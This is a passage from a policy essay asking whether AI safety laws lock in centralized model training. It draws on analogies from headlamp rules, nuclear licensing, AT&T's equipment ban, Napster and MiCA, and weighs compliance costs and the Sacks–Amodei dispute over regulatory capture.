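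The first adopter picks A because its value is 10 and B's is 4. By the time later adopters choose, A has improved and B has not, so nobody ever picks B, although a large group would have done better with it. If the two technologies start closer in value, small chance events can decide which one takes the lead.

Economists call this dependence on early events path dependence, and they disagree about how often it does harm. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, sort the claims by strength:

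- In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects, but the result is as good as any alternative.
- In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- In third-degree path dependence, the choice is worse, someone knew or could have found out, and a practical way to do better existed.

Only the last of these is an avoidable mistake, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare. If adopters in Arthur's example know the benefits and expect many others to join them, they will choose B from the start. If only one investor knows, that investor can buy the rights to B cheaply, pay the first adopters to use it and recover the money from later ones. Suppose 100 people adopt in groups of ten. Their benefits total 1,750 with B and 1,450 with A, so the owner of B can outbid the owner of A. (Liebowitz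 and Margolis give 2,090 for B, apparently because they counted an eleventh group.) A harmful lock-in therefore requires that someone who knows the better choice passes up the profit and that adopters know almost nothing, which Liebowitz and Margolis call "very restrictive conditions".

Paul David, the economist who made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of lock-in, defended path dependence in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*. He argued that path dependence is a claim about how history shapes outcomes and doesn't have to involve a market failure. That is fair, but anyone who blames a law for a bad outcome needs the stronger claim that path dependence did lead to a market failure.

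The skeptics' argument is about markets, though. *Path Dependence* (1998), an encyclopedia entry by the same two economists, Margolis and Liebowitz, found no empirical support for harmful lock-in "in private markets" and added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". In a market, they argue, the owner of a better technology can pay early adopters to try it. A law can block that route by making the technology illegal to use. If the law only adds to the cost, an investor who expects large profits can still cover it, so a ban on alternatives can lock in a technology much more easily than a paperwork requirement can.

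Ignorance can also keep a good alternative out of use. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a model by the economist Robin Cowan in which nobody knows at first how good each technology is. Using a technology improves it and shows how good it is, so people keep choosing whatever did well early on, and a better rival may never get a proper trial. A central planner could pay for such trials. Decentralized training has this problem now because nobody has compared it with centralized training at large scale using the same model and data.

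### Design standards and performance standards

A safety rule's effect on a technology depends partly on what the rule specifies. A design standard prescribes how to build something, such as a rule that every headlamp must be a sealed glass unit seven inches across. A performance standard prescribes what the finished thing must do, such as a rule that every headlamp must throw a certain amount of light on certain parts of the road.

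Design standards are more likely to lock in a technology, but they are easy to enforce, because an inspector can check the size of a headlamp with a ruler. A performance standard works only if officials have a reliable test, and it puts more of the burden of proof on whoever proposes an unusual design.

The American AI laws mostly take another approach, which scholars call management-based regulation. They let large developers write their own safety plans. This approach leaves the technical means open but assumes there is an organization that can carry out a plan.

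### Four tests

A rule has locked in a technology if all of these hold:

1. A promising alternative existed. People had built it, or had good reason to expect that it would work.
2. The rule banned the alternative or raised its cost relative to the dominant technology.
3. This effect outlasted the reason for the rule.
4. Developers turned to the alternative after the government relaxed the rule.

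The fourth test matters most because it comes closest to showing what developers would have done without the rule. Its result can still be misleading if a government starts subsidizing the alternative at the same time as it relaxes the rule, or relaxes the rule only once the alternative has become cheaper anyway. If a technology was already dominant before the rule existed, the rule can at most have helped keep it dominant.

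The one small example of a relaxed rule in AI is the single-data-center clause in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Training methods did not obviously change afterward. There was little reason to expect them to, because the order mainly required reports, and Google had trained Gemini 1.5 across several sites while the order was in force.

### Sealed-beam headlamps

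American headlamps pass all four tests. Early electric headlamps had a replaceable bulb behind a separate lens. Dirt and moisture got in and tarnished the reflector, which dimmed the lamp. Around 1940, American carmakers and state officials settled on the sealed beam, a single glass unit that contained the filament, reflector and lens. When the filament burned out, the driver replaced the whole unit. Every car used the same round seven-inch lamp, so any garage could stock it. States required sealed beams, and a federal safety standard took over the requirement in the late 1960s. By then the law also allowed a smaller size for cars with four lamps.

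Meanwhile, European carmakers had begun to use small, replaceable halogen bulbs. The lamp around the bulb could be any shape, so designers could fit it to the body of the car. The United States did not allow these lamps on new cars, so European companies had to install sealed beams on the cars they sold there. The original reason for the rule had weakened, because manufacturers had learned to protect a reflector without sealing the filament inside the same piece of glass.

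Ford wanted smoother front ends that would save fuel, so it petitioned the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to allow headlamps with replaceable bulbs instead of sealed beams. The agency agreed in 1983. Ford used the new lamps on a Lincoln for the 1984 model year, and other carmakers soon followed. Sealed beams are now rare on new cars.

Relaxing one design standard does little for the next invention if officials replace it with another. The new headlamp rule was also detailed, and it caused a similar delay a generation later. It was written for headlamps with a high beam and a low beam. By the early 2010s, drivers in Europe could buy adaptive lamps, which keep the high beam on but dim the part that would dazzle an oncoming driver. Toyota asked NHTSA in 2013 to allow them, and the agency did so in 2022, after Congress had ordered it to.

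An AI law would resemble the headlamp rule if it specified where developers must train a model or who must own the chips, but none of the five laws does. The closest is the EU's requirement to protect a model's physical infrastructure, which is worded loosely enough to allow several arrangements. The headlamp rule also banned the alternative on every new car sold in the US, whereas the AI laws add duties and apply only to large models.

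Headlamps are unusually good evidence because Europe allowed designs that the United States banned, so people could see in Europe what carmakers did without the rule. A similar comparison may become possible for AI. China has no compute threshold, so if thresholds were holding back decentralized training, that kind of training should grow faster among developers who serve only the Chinese market. American limits on chip exports would complicate the comparison because they give Chinese developers a separate reason to pool scattered chips.

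### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear licensing seems to follow the same pattern on a much larger scale. Every commercial power reactor now operating in the United States is a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool its core. Part 50, the country's main licensing rule, dates from 1956. In a release, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) acknowledges that Part 50 was "built around light-water reactor technology", while many new designs work differently.

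Some of Part 50's requirements make little sense for reactors other than light-water reactors, so developers of those designs have to ask for exemptions. One requirement sets a maximum temperature for the metal tubes that hold the fuel if a light-water reactor loses its coolant. The Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor from the American company X-energy, has no such tubes. Its fuel consists of small particles, each with a coating meant to contain radioactive material even at very high temperatures. According to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026), this design should need an emergency planning zone of only 400 meters, compared with 10 miles for a conventional plant.

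The first two tests are therefore fairly easy to pass. Alternatives existed, since Britain built gas-cooled reactors and Canada built reactors cooled with heavy water. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* describes the mismatch between new designs and old rules as "a persistent source of delay, uncertainty, and regulatory friction". The institute advocates nuclear power, but the mismatch also appears costly in the NRC's own analysis. In a 2023 draft, the agency estimated that a licensing process open to all reactor types would save the industry and the agency a combined $53.6–68.2 million for a single applicant, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*.

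That is a lot of money for a startup but not for a power plant. TerraPower, which is developing a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, has estimated that its first plant will cost up to $4 billion. The saving would be less than 2 percent of that, so it could change the choice of reactor only if two designs cost almost the same. Years of delay could matter more, because investors pay interest while they wait and may give up if they can't tell when a license will arrive.

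#### What came before the rule

Light-water reactors took the lead because of events that preceded the licensing rule and were separate from it. Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) argues that engineers considered light water inferior to other technologies, and that it won because the US Navy adopted it early for submarines and developed it intensively. By the time rival designs were ready for the civilian market, light water had a long head start. The first nuclear submarine, the light-water *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955, the year before Part 50 appeared. Work on the country's first full-scale nuclear power plant, which also used light water, had begun in 1954.

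The government also spent heavily on the industry. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) found that the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, accounted for about 20 percent of federal research spending just after the Second World War. Power reactors received around 40 percent of the commission's research budget on average. The government also subsidized the industry through a law limiting its liability for accidents. The study estimates that through 2005 this subsidy was worth at least as much as all the commission's spending on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972, though it calls the value highly uncertain.

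Part 50 did not shut out other reactors either. In 1968, the commission permitted construction of Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled plant in Colorado. It suffered from leaks and other technical problems, and its owner closed it in 1989. Its failure had little to do with licensing, though one plant with an unusual design doesn't prove that gas cooling was a poor choice. After 1978, American utilities ordered no new reactors of any type for about thirty years, so the licensing rule had little chance to steer them toward light water during that time.

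Part 50 could still have widened light water's lead. Each light-water license gave officials and engineers more experience with that kind of reactor, while a developer with a different design had to spend time explaining it to them. This is an example of Arthur's increasing returns within a regulator. It is probably the best argument that the rule contributed to lock-in, but the rule's effect is hard to separate from the effects of the Navy's choice and the subsidies.

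#### What changed in 2026

The NRC has now written a rule, Part 53, that covers any type of reactor instead of assuming a light-water design. *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) sets out the rule, which took effect on 29 April. Developers may choose between it and the older rules, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond explains in *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*.

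This should be an ideal opportunity to apply the fourth test, but the change had started before the new rule did. On 4 March, the NRC approved construction of TerraPower's reactor under the existing Part 50, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor* (2026). It was the first approval for a commercial reactor not cooled by light water in more than 40 years, and Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026) reports that work was under way by late April. (The Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor* (2026) calls it the first such permit the NRC has ever issued. Both descriptions can be right, because the NRC did not exist until 1975 and its predecessor issued the earlier permits.)

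In November, the NRC approved construction of four Xe-100 reactors at a chemical plant in Texas. The developer had applied in March 2025, more than a year before Part 53 took effect. The NRC's chairman said the agency had kept to an 18-month schedule. An agency official expects reviews under Part 53 to take 18 months or less, so this review under the old rule was already about as fast as those expected under the new one.

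X-energy's chief executive partly credited reforms that Congress had ordered over the previous six years. The NRC also reviewed the Texas application using a newer method for assessing risk in any type of reactor. Officials had therefore made the old rule more flexible before replacing it. Funding had changed too, because both projects belong to a federal program that supports advanced reactors. The two approvals show that Part 50 no longer prevented alternatives by 2026, but they can't show how much it had discouraged them earlier.

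Approval also doesn't guarantee that a reactor will be built. Dow, the chemical company that owns the Texas site, is weighing the cost and has not decided whether to build there. Better evidence would come from developers who switch from planned light-water reactors because of Part 53, or who revive projects they had shelved because of the old rule.

The clearest similarity to AI is that the dominant method came before the rules. Companies trained their largest models centrally before any government set a compute threshold, just as the Navy chose light water before Part 50. New York's registration form, with its fields for shareholders and office addresses, resembles a licensing form written for one kind of reactor. But reactor developers need permission to start building, while none of the five AI laws requires a license before training begins. If governments adopted Amodei's proposal to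 let them block risky training, AI rules would more closely resemble nuclear licensing, and officials' familiarity with the usual methods would matter more.

### AT&T and outside equipment

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T provided most American telephone service and did not let customers attach anything it had not supplied to the network. The ban was part of its tariffs, the terms of service it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). AT&T argued that outside equipment could damage the network or injure its workers. It also earned money renting out telephones that its subsidiary made.

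The ban covered even the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece so that other people in the room couldn't hear the conversation. The FCC sided with AT&T, but a federal appeals court overruled it in 1956. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, then sold the Carterfone, which connected telephone calls to two-way radios so that a caller in an office could talk to someone in a remote oil field. The caller's handset rested in a cradle, so the device had no electrical connection to the telephone line. AT&T still objected, but in 1968 the FCC struck down the ban.

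AT&T next required customers to connect outside equipment through a protective device that it supplied and charged for. In 1970, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that uncontrolled connections could harm the network, but that the FCC could prevent this by certifying equipment. The FCC adopted a certification program in the mid-1970s, which let anyone sell a telephone, answering machine or modem that stayed within limits on things like voltage and signal strength. Many companies did, so this case passes the fourth test more clearly than nuclear power does.

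AT&T's ban is a poor example of a safety rule causing lock-in by accident. AT&T wrote the ban to apply to its own customers and profited from it. The safety argument was partly true, which made it useful to the company, but a rule concerned only with safety would have held AT&T's telephones to the same limits as everyone else's.

The AI rules closest to AT&T's are the terms of service that stop customers from training competing models on a company's outputs. Companies with a commercial interest wrote these terms, and governments have begun to support them on security grounds. Compute thresholds differ because they place their heaviest duties on the largest companies. Even the match with terms of service is loose. AT&T had a monopoly backed by law, while a developer refused by one AI company can try another or use an open-weight model. Training on a model's outputs, known as distillation,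 can also copy some of what makes the model valuable, whereas a modem did not copy the telephone network.

The FCC's solution is attractive for AI because it made the rules depend on what the equipment did rather than who made it. It worked because engineers could measure a dangerous voltage on a test bench, but no one can yet test a model for every dangerous ability nearly as reliably.

### Cars without drivers

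American vehicle safety standards were written for human drivers. They specified where controls had to be in relation to the driver and what the driver had to be able to see. When Google asked how they applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals, NHTSA replied in 2016 that for several standards it would treat the self-driving system as the driver. It could not reasonably do this for every standard, because the braking standard, for example, required a control operated by foot.

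Exemptions partly made up for safety standards that assumed a human driver. In 2020, NHTSA exempted a small delivery vehicle made by the startup Nuro, which had no room for a person inside, from requirements for mirrors and a windshield. But the usual exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year, too few to recover the cost of a factory. In 2022, the agency revised its standards for protecting people in a crash so that they no longer assume manual controls, and in September 2025 it announced plans to adapt several other standards.

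These rules shaped the vehicles more than the self-driving technology. Waymo, Google's sister company, installed its system in ordinary cars with steering wheels and pedals, and by 2020 it was carrying paying passengers in Phoenix without a driver. General Motors developed the Origin, a shuttle without manual controls, but dropped it in 2024, citing both regulatory uncertainty and the lower cost of using a conventional car. Its self-driving unit had been in serious trouble since one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. The case passes the first two tests, but the effect was limited because an unnecessary steering wheel costs little.

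The AI laws are likewise written for a single developer. Whether a pool of contributors counts as a "group of persons acting in concert" is a question much like whether software counts as a driver. Officials can sometimes settle such questions by interpretation, but only as far as the wording allows. If the wording can't be read to cover a pool, the pool can comply by setting up a company to sign the forms, much as Waymo complied by keeping the steering wheel.

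That comparison fails when the duty has a practical purpose. An unused steering wheel does no harm, but a company that signs the forms for a training run it can't stop gives officials the false impression that somebody is in control.

### File sharing after Napster

Legal pressure on central operators can also push a technology toward decentralization. Napster, which appeared in 1999, let people copy music directly from one another's computers, but its servers kept an index of who had which songs. Record companies sued that December. In 2001, a federal appeals court held that Napster could be liable for its users' copyright infringement, partly because it could search its index for infringing songs and block the people who shared them. Napster shut down its service that summer.

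Napster's successors had no central index. In Gnutella, each user's computer passed searches on to several others. Kazaa and similar programs used the faster of their users' computers to index files. The music and film industries sued Grokster and StreamCast, two companies that distributed such software. In 2004 the same appeals court ruled for the companies because they had no central index and no direct control over what users shared.

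Searching on early Gnutella was worse than on Napster because searches passed from computer to computer and clogged slow connections. Developers and users accepted this partly because the design removed the obvious target for a lawsuit. This reverses the condition for lock-in, because the decentralized design has greater drawbacks without the law (*D* > *C*) but smaller ones once the law's burdens are added to both designs (*D* + *s* < *C* + *r*).

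Gnutella appeared in March 2000, after the record companies had sued Napster but almost a year before the appeals court ruled, so the ruling cannot have prompted it. Some programmers also wanted a network without an owner for its own sake. The lawsuit probably sped up a move to decentralized file sharing that also had other causes.

The Supreme Court closed much of the gap in 2005, when it unanimously held in the Grokster case that a company could be liable if it distributed software with the aim of promoting infringement. Because liability now depended on the company's aim, leaving out a central index was no longer enough to escape it. The European definition of a provider is similarly hard to avoid, because it can cover someone who has others develop a model and does none of the training.

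The AI laws resemble the Napster ruling when they place duties on one company but not on a chain of unrelated developers doing the same work. But anyone with a home computer could join Gnutella, whereas pre-training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips. In the earlier example of a $150 million training run, a pool costs $50 million more than a data center. A law would push a developer from the data center to the pool only if it added over $50 million more to the data center's cost than to the pool's. Reporting duties are very unlikely to do that, though a ban might. Fine-tuning and merging are more like file sharing because they are cheap and need no organizer.

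### Crypto-assets and the word "fully"

The Napster ruling unintentionally encouraged decentralization, but the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) deliberately exempts some decentralized services. Since December 2024, companies that exchange or hold crypto-assets, such as Bitcoin, for customers have needed authorization from a national regulator, although member states could give existing companies extra time. According to one of the regulation's recitals, services provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary" should fall outside its scope.

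MiCA, the EU's crypto-asset regulation, does not cover fully decentralized services, which might include a blockchain program that lets people exchange one crypto-asset for another. In practice, though, a company may run the website that most people use to reach the program, and holders of special tokens may be able to vote to change its fees. MiCA can still apply when only part of a service is decentralized, and it does not define "fully". A company that wants to avoid the rules therefore has reason both to give up control and to hide any control it keeps.

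The same difficulty would arise if an AI law exempted fully decentralized training. Even Covenant-72B had too much central control to qualify, so the exemption might cover nothing at first. It could still influence later projects, because an organizer might give up the power to stop a run or delay a release in order to qualify. Those are two of the powers that matter most in an emergency.

MiCA is weak evidence that exemptions have this effect. Developers were building decentralized exchanges years before the regulation existed, mainly for technical and ideological reasons, and the full rules are still recent. MiCA also has a different aim from AI safety rules. It mainly protects customers and market integrity, so people who choose an unregulated exchange bear much of the risk themselves. If a dangerous model escaped regulation because nobody controlled it, most of the people it harmed would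 not have chosen that risk.

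## Compliance costs and other forces that concentrate training

Large companies have strong reasons unrelated to the law to train their models centrally, so compliance costs could explain only the concentration that those reasons don't.

### Chips, networks, money and staff

The hardest part of competing with a large data center is gathering enough chips. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips were equivalent to 15.7 million Nvidia H100s. The largest data centers each held the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2 percent of the total. A decentralized network would therefore have plenty of chips if their owners wanted to join, but few have. The largest active network that Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's, achieved about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, while a Microsoft site in Atlanta could reach about 3 × 10²⁰. At those speeds, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would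 take three and a half years on the network and about four days in Atlanta.

The need for fast connections used to be an equally strong reason to keep the chips together. A data center network often gives each chip 400 gigabits per second, more than 6,000 times a typical household's upload speed. Software has since made up for much of this gap. Covenant AI cut the traffic by a factor of about 4,400 by compressing the data and exchanging it rarely. Epoch AI is now optimistic that training can work over slow connections, but much less optimistic that pools can collect the chips.

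Those chips are expensive. Epoch AI estimates that one gigawatt-scale site costs about $30 billion. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and WIRED has since written that a competitive model takes billions in capital. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A newcomer can rent chips for a single training run, but the leading companies also pay for the experiments that come before it.

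*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that energy made up only 2–6 percent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, while staff made up 29–49 percent. The scarcity of electricity matters more than its price. It pushes companies to split training runs between sites, but it can also concentrate ownership of training by favoring companies rich enough to sign contracts for gigawatts.

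The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes a loop in which a company with more users collects more data, improves its service and attracts still more users. Business customers also complain that switching to another model is expensive.

### Which came first

In May 2020, Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs exclusively for OpenAI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months before Executive Order 14110. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP ends at about the time the first European duties began, before the state laws took effect. The Carnegie Endowment counted five to ten American companies making frontier systems in June 2025, when none of those state laws was in force.

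Developers can react to a law before it takes effect, so the dates don't rule out some influence. But the early laws were mainly going to require paperwork, which seems very unlikely to have led anyone to spend billions on a data center.

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in August 2026 that AI tends to concentrate power "for reasons that have nothing to do with regulation", because better models need ever more computing. He wants more regulation, and this view helps his case, but the chronology supports it.

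### Prime Intellect's change of course

The startup Prime Intellect had more reason than most to stay decentralized, having trained INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2 on scattered computers. But it trained INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, on a single cluster of 512 chips for about two months. In October 2026, Palazzolo's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* described the company, which investors had valued at $1 billion in July, as a "neocloud", a newer kind of cloud provider that specializes in AI.

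Safety law can't plausibly explain the move. Even if the 512 chips had run at full speed for the whole two months, they would have performed about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Adding the pre-training of the open-weight model that Prime Intellect started from still leaves the total below half the lowest threshold for safety duties. The company could have trained INTELLECT-3 over the internet without taking on any of those duties.

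The simpler explanation is that a cluster is easier to work with and wastes less time. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to avoid training over the internet for the same reason, since they can afford more efficient data centers. It also thinks INTELLECT-3 could help later decentralized projects, because the model's training method, asynchronous reinforcement learning, also works across scattered computers. One company's choices are weak evidence about a whole field, but here a committed supporter of decentralized training chose a cluster without legal pressure.

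### Compliance costs and the price of a run

Estimates of what the AI safety laws cost developers are scarce and poor. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110. The department expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, or about $1 million at $200 an hour. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls such official estimates "notoriously unreliable". Its paper *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* asked chatbots to play compliance officers facing a California privacy rule. Two of them estimated 400–580 hours of work in the first year, while the state estimated 120. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, though officials do have a reason to underestimate the work.

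Since there is no good figure for compliance costs, it is more useful to ask how large they would have to be to matter. The table assumes either a light burden of $100,000 a year, about 500 hours of work, or a heavy one of $5 million, enough for twenty well-paid specialists. The training run costs come from Jack Clark's 2024 estimates, scaled down for the lowest threshold. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to an earlier version of California's bill, similarly cites experts who estimate that a run at the state's threshold would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars.

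| Training compute | Price of the run | Light burden as a share | Heavy burden as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | $70,000–100,000 | 100–140% | 50–70 times the price |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $7–10 million | 1–1.4% | 50–70% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $70–100 million | 0.1–0.14% | 5–7% |

The heavy burden is unrealistic at 10²³ FLOP, because an open-source developer in Europe has to write only two short documents. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the American laws apply their heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so $5 million would be less than 1 percent of revenue. The cost is most likely to hurt a small company just above 10²⁵ FLOP in Europe, where the rules have no revenue threshold to exempt it and the maximum fine of €15 million is more than the training run would cost.

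These costs fall on small developers whether they train in a data center or in a pool. Only extra costs for the pool, such as writing contracts with dozens of chip owners, could affect the choice of method. If the law added $1 million to the cost of a pooled run of 10²⁶ operations, it would change the decision only when the pool was otherwise cheaper by less than about 1.4 percent. At 10²⁵ operations, the margin would be 10–14 percent. For now, pools are more expensive by a much larger margin, because spreading a run over many sites wastes compute.

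### Evidence from privacy and labor law

There is better evidence on how compliance costs affected other industries. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. They tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for jobs such as advertising and measuring audiences. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent.

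The measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of the vendors' market shares. If three vendors have 50, 30 and 20 percent of a market, the sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. If the shares change to 60, 25 and 15 percent, it rises 17 percent, to 0.445.

Companies owned by Google and Facebook accounted for much of the rise. The websites chose these vendors themselves, without any regulator favoring them, perhaps because a well-known vendor seemed safer. A hospital choosing an AI model might likewise prefer one from a large company with a legal department to one from a pool whose members can't be identified.

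The overall increase in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted among advertising vendors, the group regulators watched most closely. The overall increase may have faded because websites stopped expecting strict enforcement. An early increase in concentration after an AI law might therefore also be temporary, unless officials enforced the law strictly.

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) studied a size limit like those in AI laws. French companies with 50 or more employees face extra labor rules, including a duty to set up a works council. Using administrative records and patents, the economists found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Companies just under the limit also responded less than others when demand for their products grew, because a successful invention would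 lead them to hire more people and become subject to the rules.

They then built a model of the economy and fitted it to these data. In the model, the rules act like a tax on profits of roughly 2.5 percent and lower total innovation by 5 to 6 percent. Most of the loss is in minor improvements, because a company with a major invention expects to grow far past 50 employees and so has little reason to stop at 49.

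If AI developers behave similarly, thresholds should have little effect on companies racing to build the best model, since staying below one would soon leave them far behind. Thresholds should matter more to a developer that would otherwise stop training just above one. Training with 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 1.05 × 10²⁵ would barely weaken a model, and in Europe it could save a small company a lot of work. Pools might also stay just below a threshold as they grow, but so might any small company with a rented cluster.

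### Do developers stay below the thresholds?

Nobody seems to have shown that developers limit training compute to stay under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The clearest sign would be an unusual number of models just below it, like the unusual number of French companies with 49 employees, one fewer than the number at which many regulations take effect. But French companies report how many people they employ, while outside estimates of a model's training compute can easily be off by a factor of two, so even a large cluster might not show up in public data. The European Commission is better placed to find one because it can request documents from providers.

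Developers can also avoid European rules by keeping a model out of Europe, and Meta's licenses provide a rough test of this. In 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, which was well above the European threshold, under a license that Europeans could use. A few months later, it barred people and companies based in the EU from using the Llama 3.2 models that could process images, the smaller of which was far below the threshold. Meta had earlier blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation for such decisions, against a background that included disputes over training on personal data. European law therefore affected where Meta offered its models, but the compute threshold can't explain which ones it withheld.

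Both releases came before the duties applied, and providers have been subject to fines for only four months. Avoidance may appear later, particularly among developers reaching 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time.

### The dispute over regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or its leading companies, shapes regulation to its own advantage. For months, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, has accused Anthropic of attempting it. After Amodei published the November plan for frontier legislation, Sacks wrote that its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", particularly if they sell a single family of models (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He said the plan would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are adopting.

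If each model needed a risk assessment costing $1 million, a laboratory with one main model would pay $1 million, while a firm that had adapted forty models for its clients would pay $40 million. This is a better argument than the usual complaint about red tape because it concerns how companies build models as well as how big the companies are. The difference in costs depends largely on whether the law treats an adapted model as a new one, which today's laws rarely do.

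Sacks also objects to the compute threshold. In October, he warned that a bill then circulating in Congress, which he attributed to Anthropic, would eventually cover "most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He noted that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. On its own, that threshold would cover some startups, since they can afford a training run of that size.

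But the framework Anthropic (2026) published in June covers a developer above 10²⁵ FLOP only if the developer also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If a federal law kept both the compute and the financial tests, it would cover few startups. The spending test would cover a company that had raised billions and sold almost nothing, though the state laws do not treat such a company as "large". A pool whose members together spent $360 million on computing would be exempt.

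Amodei says Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies and help their smaller rivals, and cites the revenue limit in SB 53 as an example. He overstated the exemption in the August post when he claimed that the law completely exempts companies below the limit, because a California State Assembly analysis describes a less stringent transparency report for frontier developers with lower revenues. Still, the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) agrees that neither California's law nor New York's is meant for small developers. Lawfare notes that startups are less convinced that the revenue limit protects them. An Anthropic official told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup reaching $500 million in revenue, but the magazine suggested a handful might.

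Some of Amodei's other positions fit poorly with the theory that Anthropic wants protection from competitors. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as opposing a broad federal ban on state AI laws and any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company writing rules purely for its own benefit would probably ask for the ban and for weaker liability, although a patchwork of state laws is easier for a company with many lawyers. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system, whereas Amodei wants liability and regulation together.

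Some supporters of AI regulation also worry about capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favors regulating AI companies but objects to letting the company winning the race decide how. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV*, replies to Sacks that licensing does not have to end in capture and that many industries do well under safety regulation. Both can be right, since Karpf is concerned with who drafts the rules and Kahn with whether rules should exist.

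Rules can also favor the leading companies without those companies planning it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of state bills through June 2026 by a Washington think tank, found that the strictest bills failed and that the ones that passed were modest and resembled what the industry already did. Complying with such a law costs little for a company that already publishes a safety plan and has staff to carry it out. A project organized differently has to create both from scratch. Legislators may have copied existing practice because it was the only practice they could observe.

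Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) argue in *AI regulation* that governments use AI rules to promote national interests, while companies try to influence those rules for their own. If rules differ between countries, companies can move to the most lenient one (arbitrage), but they also face the expense of a fragmented system. Countries with similar interests may respond by agreeing on common rules within a small club, though Lancieri and colleagues expect strong pressure toward isolation. Fragmentation would be especially hard on a pool, because its members may live in a dozen countries, while a company can choose one location for its data center.

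### Protecting a company or protecting a method

Sacks and Amodei argue mostly about which companies will survive. A rule can affect that without affecting whether those companies train in one data center or across a thousand homes, and vice versa.

An expensive yearly audit, required of every developer regardless of training method, would favor rich companies over poor ones but give none of them a reason to train at a single site. A requirement to train only in certified data centers would do the opposite if anyone could rent space in them. It would let new companies enter the market freely but make it illegal to train on a pool of home computers. The American headlamp rule similarly fixed the lamp's design but let any manufacturer make it.

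A law could also weaken the leading companies without making centralized training less common. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to slow the most advanced developers and let others catch up. But the companies best placed to catch up, such as Meta and DeepSeek, also train their models on their own large clusters.

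## Proposals to keep training centralized or to make the rules neutral

Some proposals would keep training in large, supervised clusters because officials can find those clusters and shut them down. Others would rewrite the safety rules to fit a pool of contributors or a hobbyist's merged model as well as they fit a company. Supporters of the two approaches disagree about whether a model that nobody can stop is a worse danger than a few organizations controlling AI.

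### The case for large clusters

A government can stop a training run only if it knows about the run and can reach someone who controls it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that computing helps with both because officials can detect training by its physical equipment and heavy electricity use, and can restrict who buys advanced chips.

Smaller clusters are harder to detect. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a data center with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with the power of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100.

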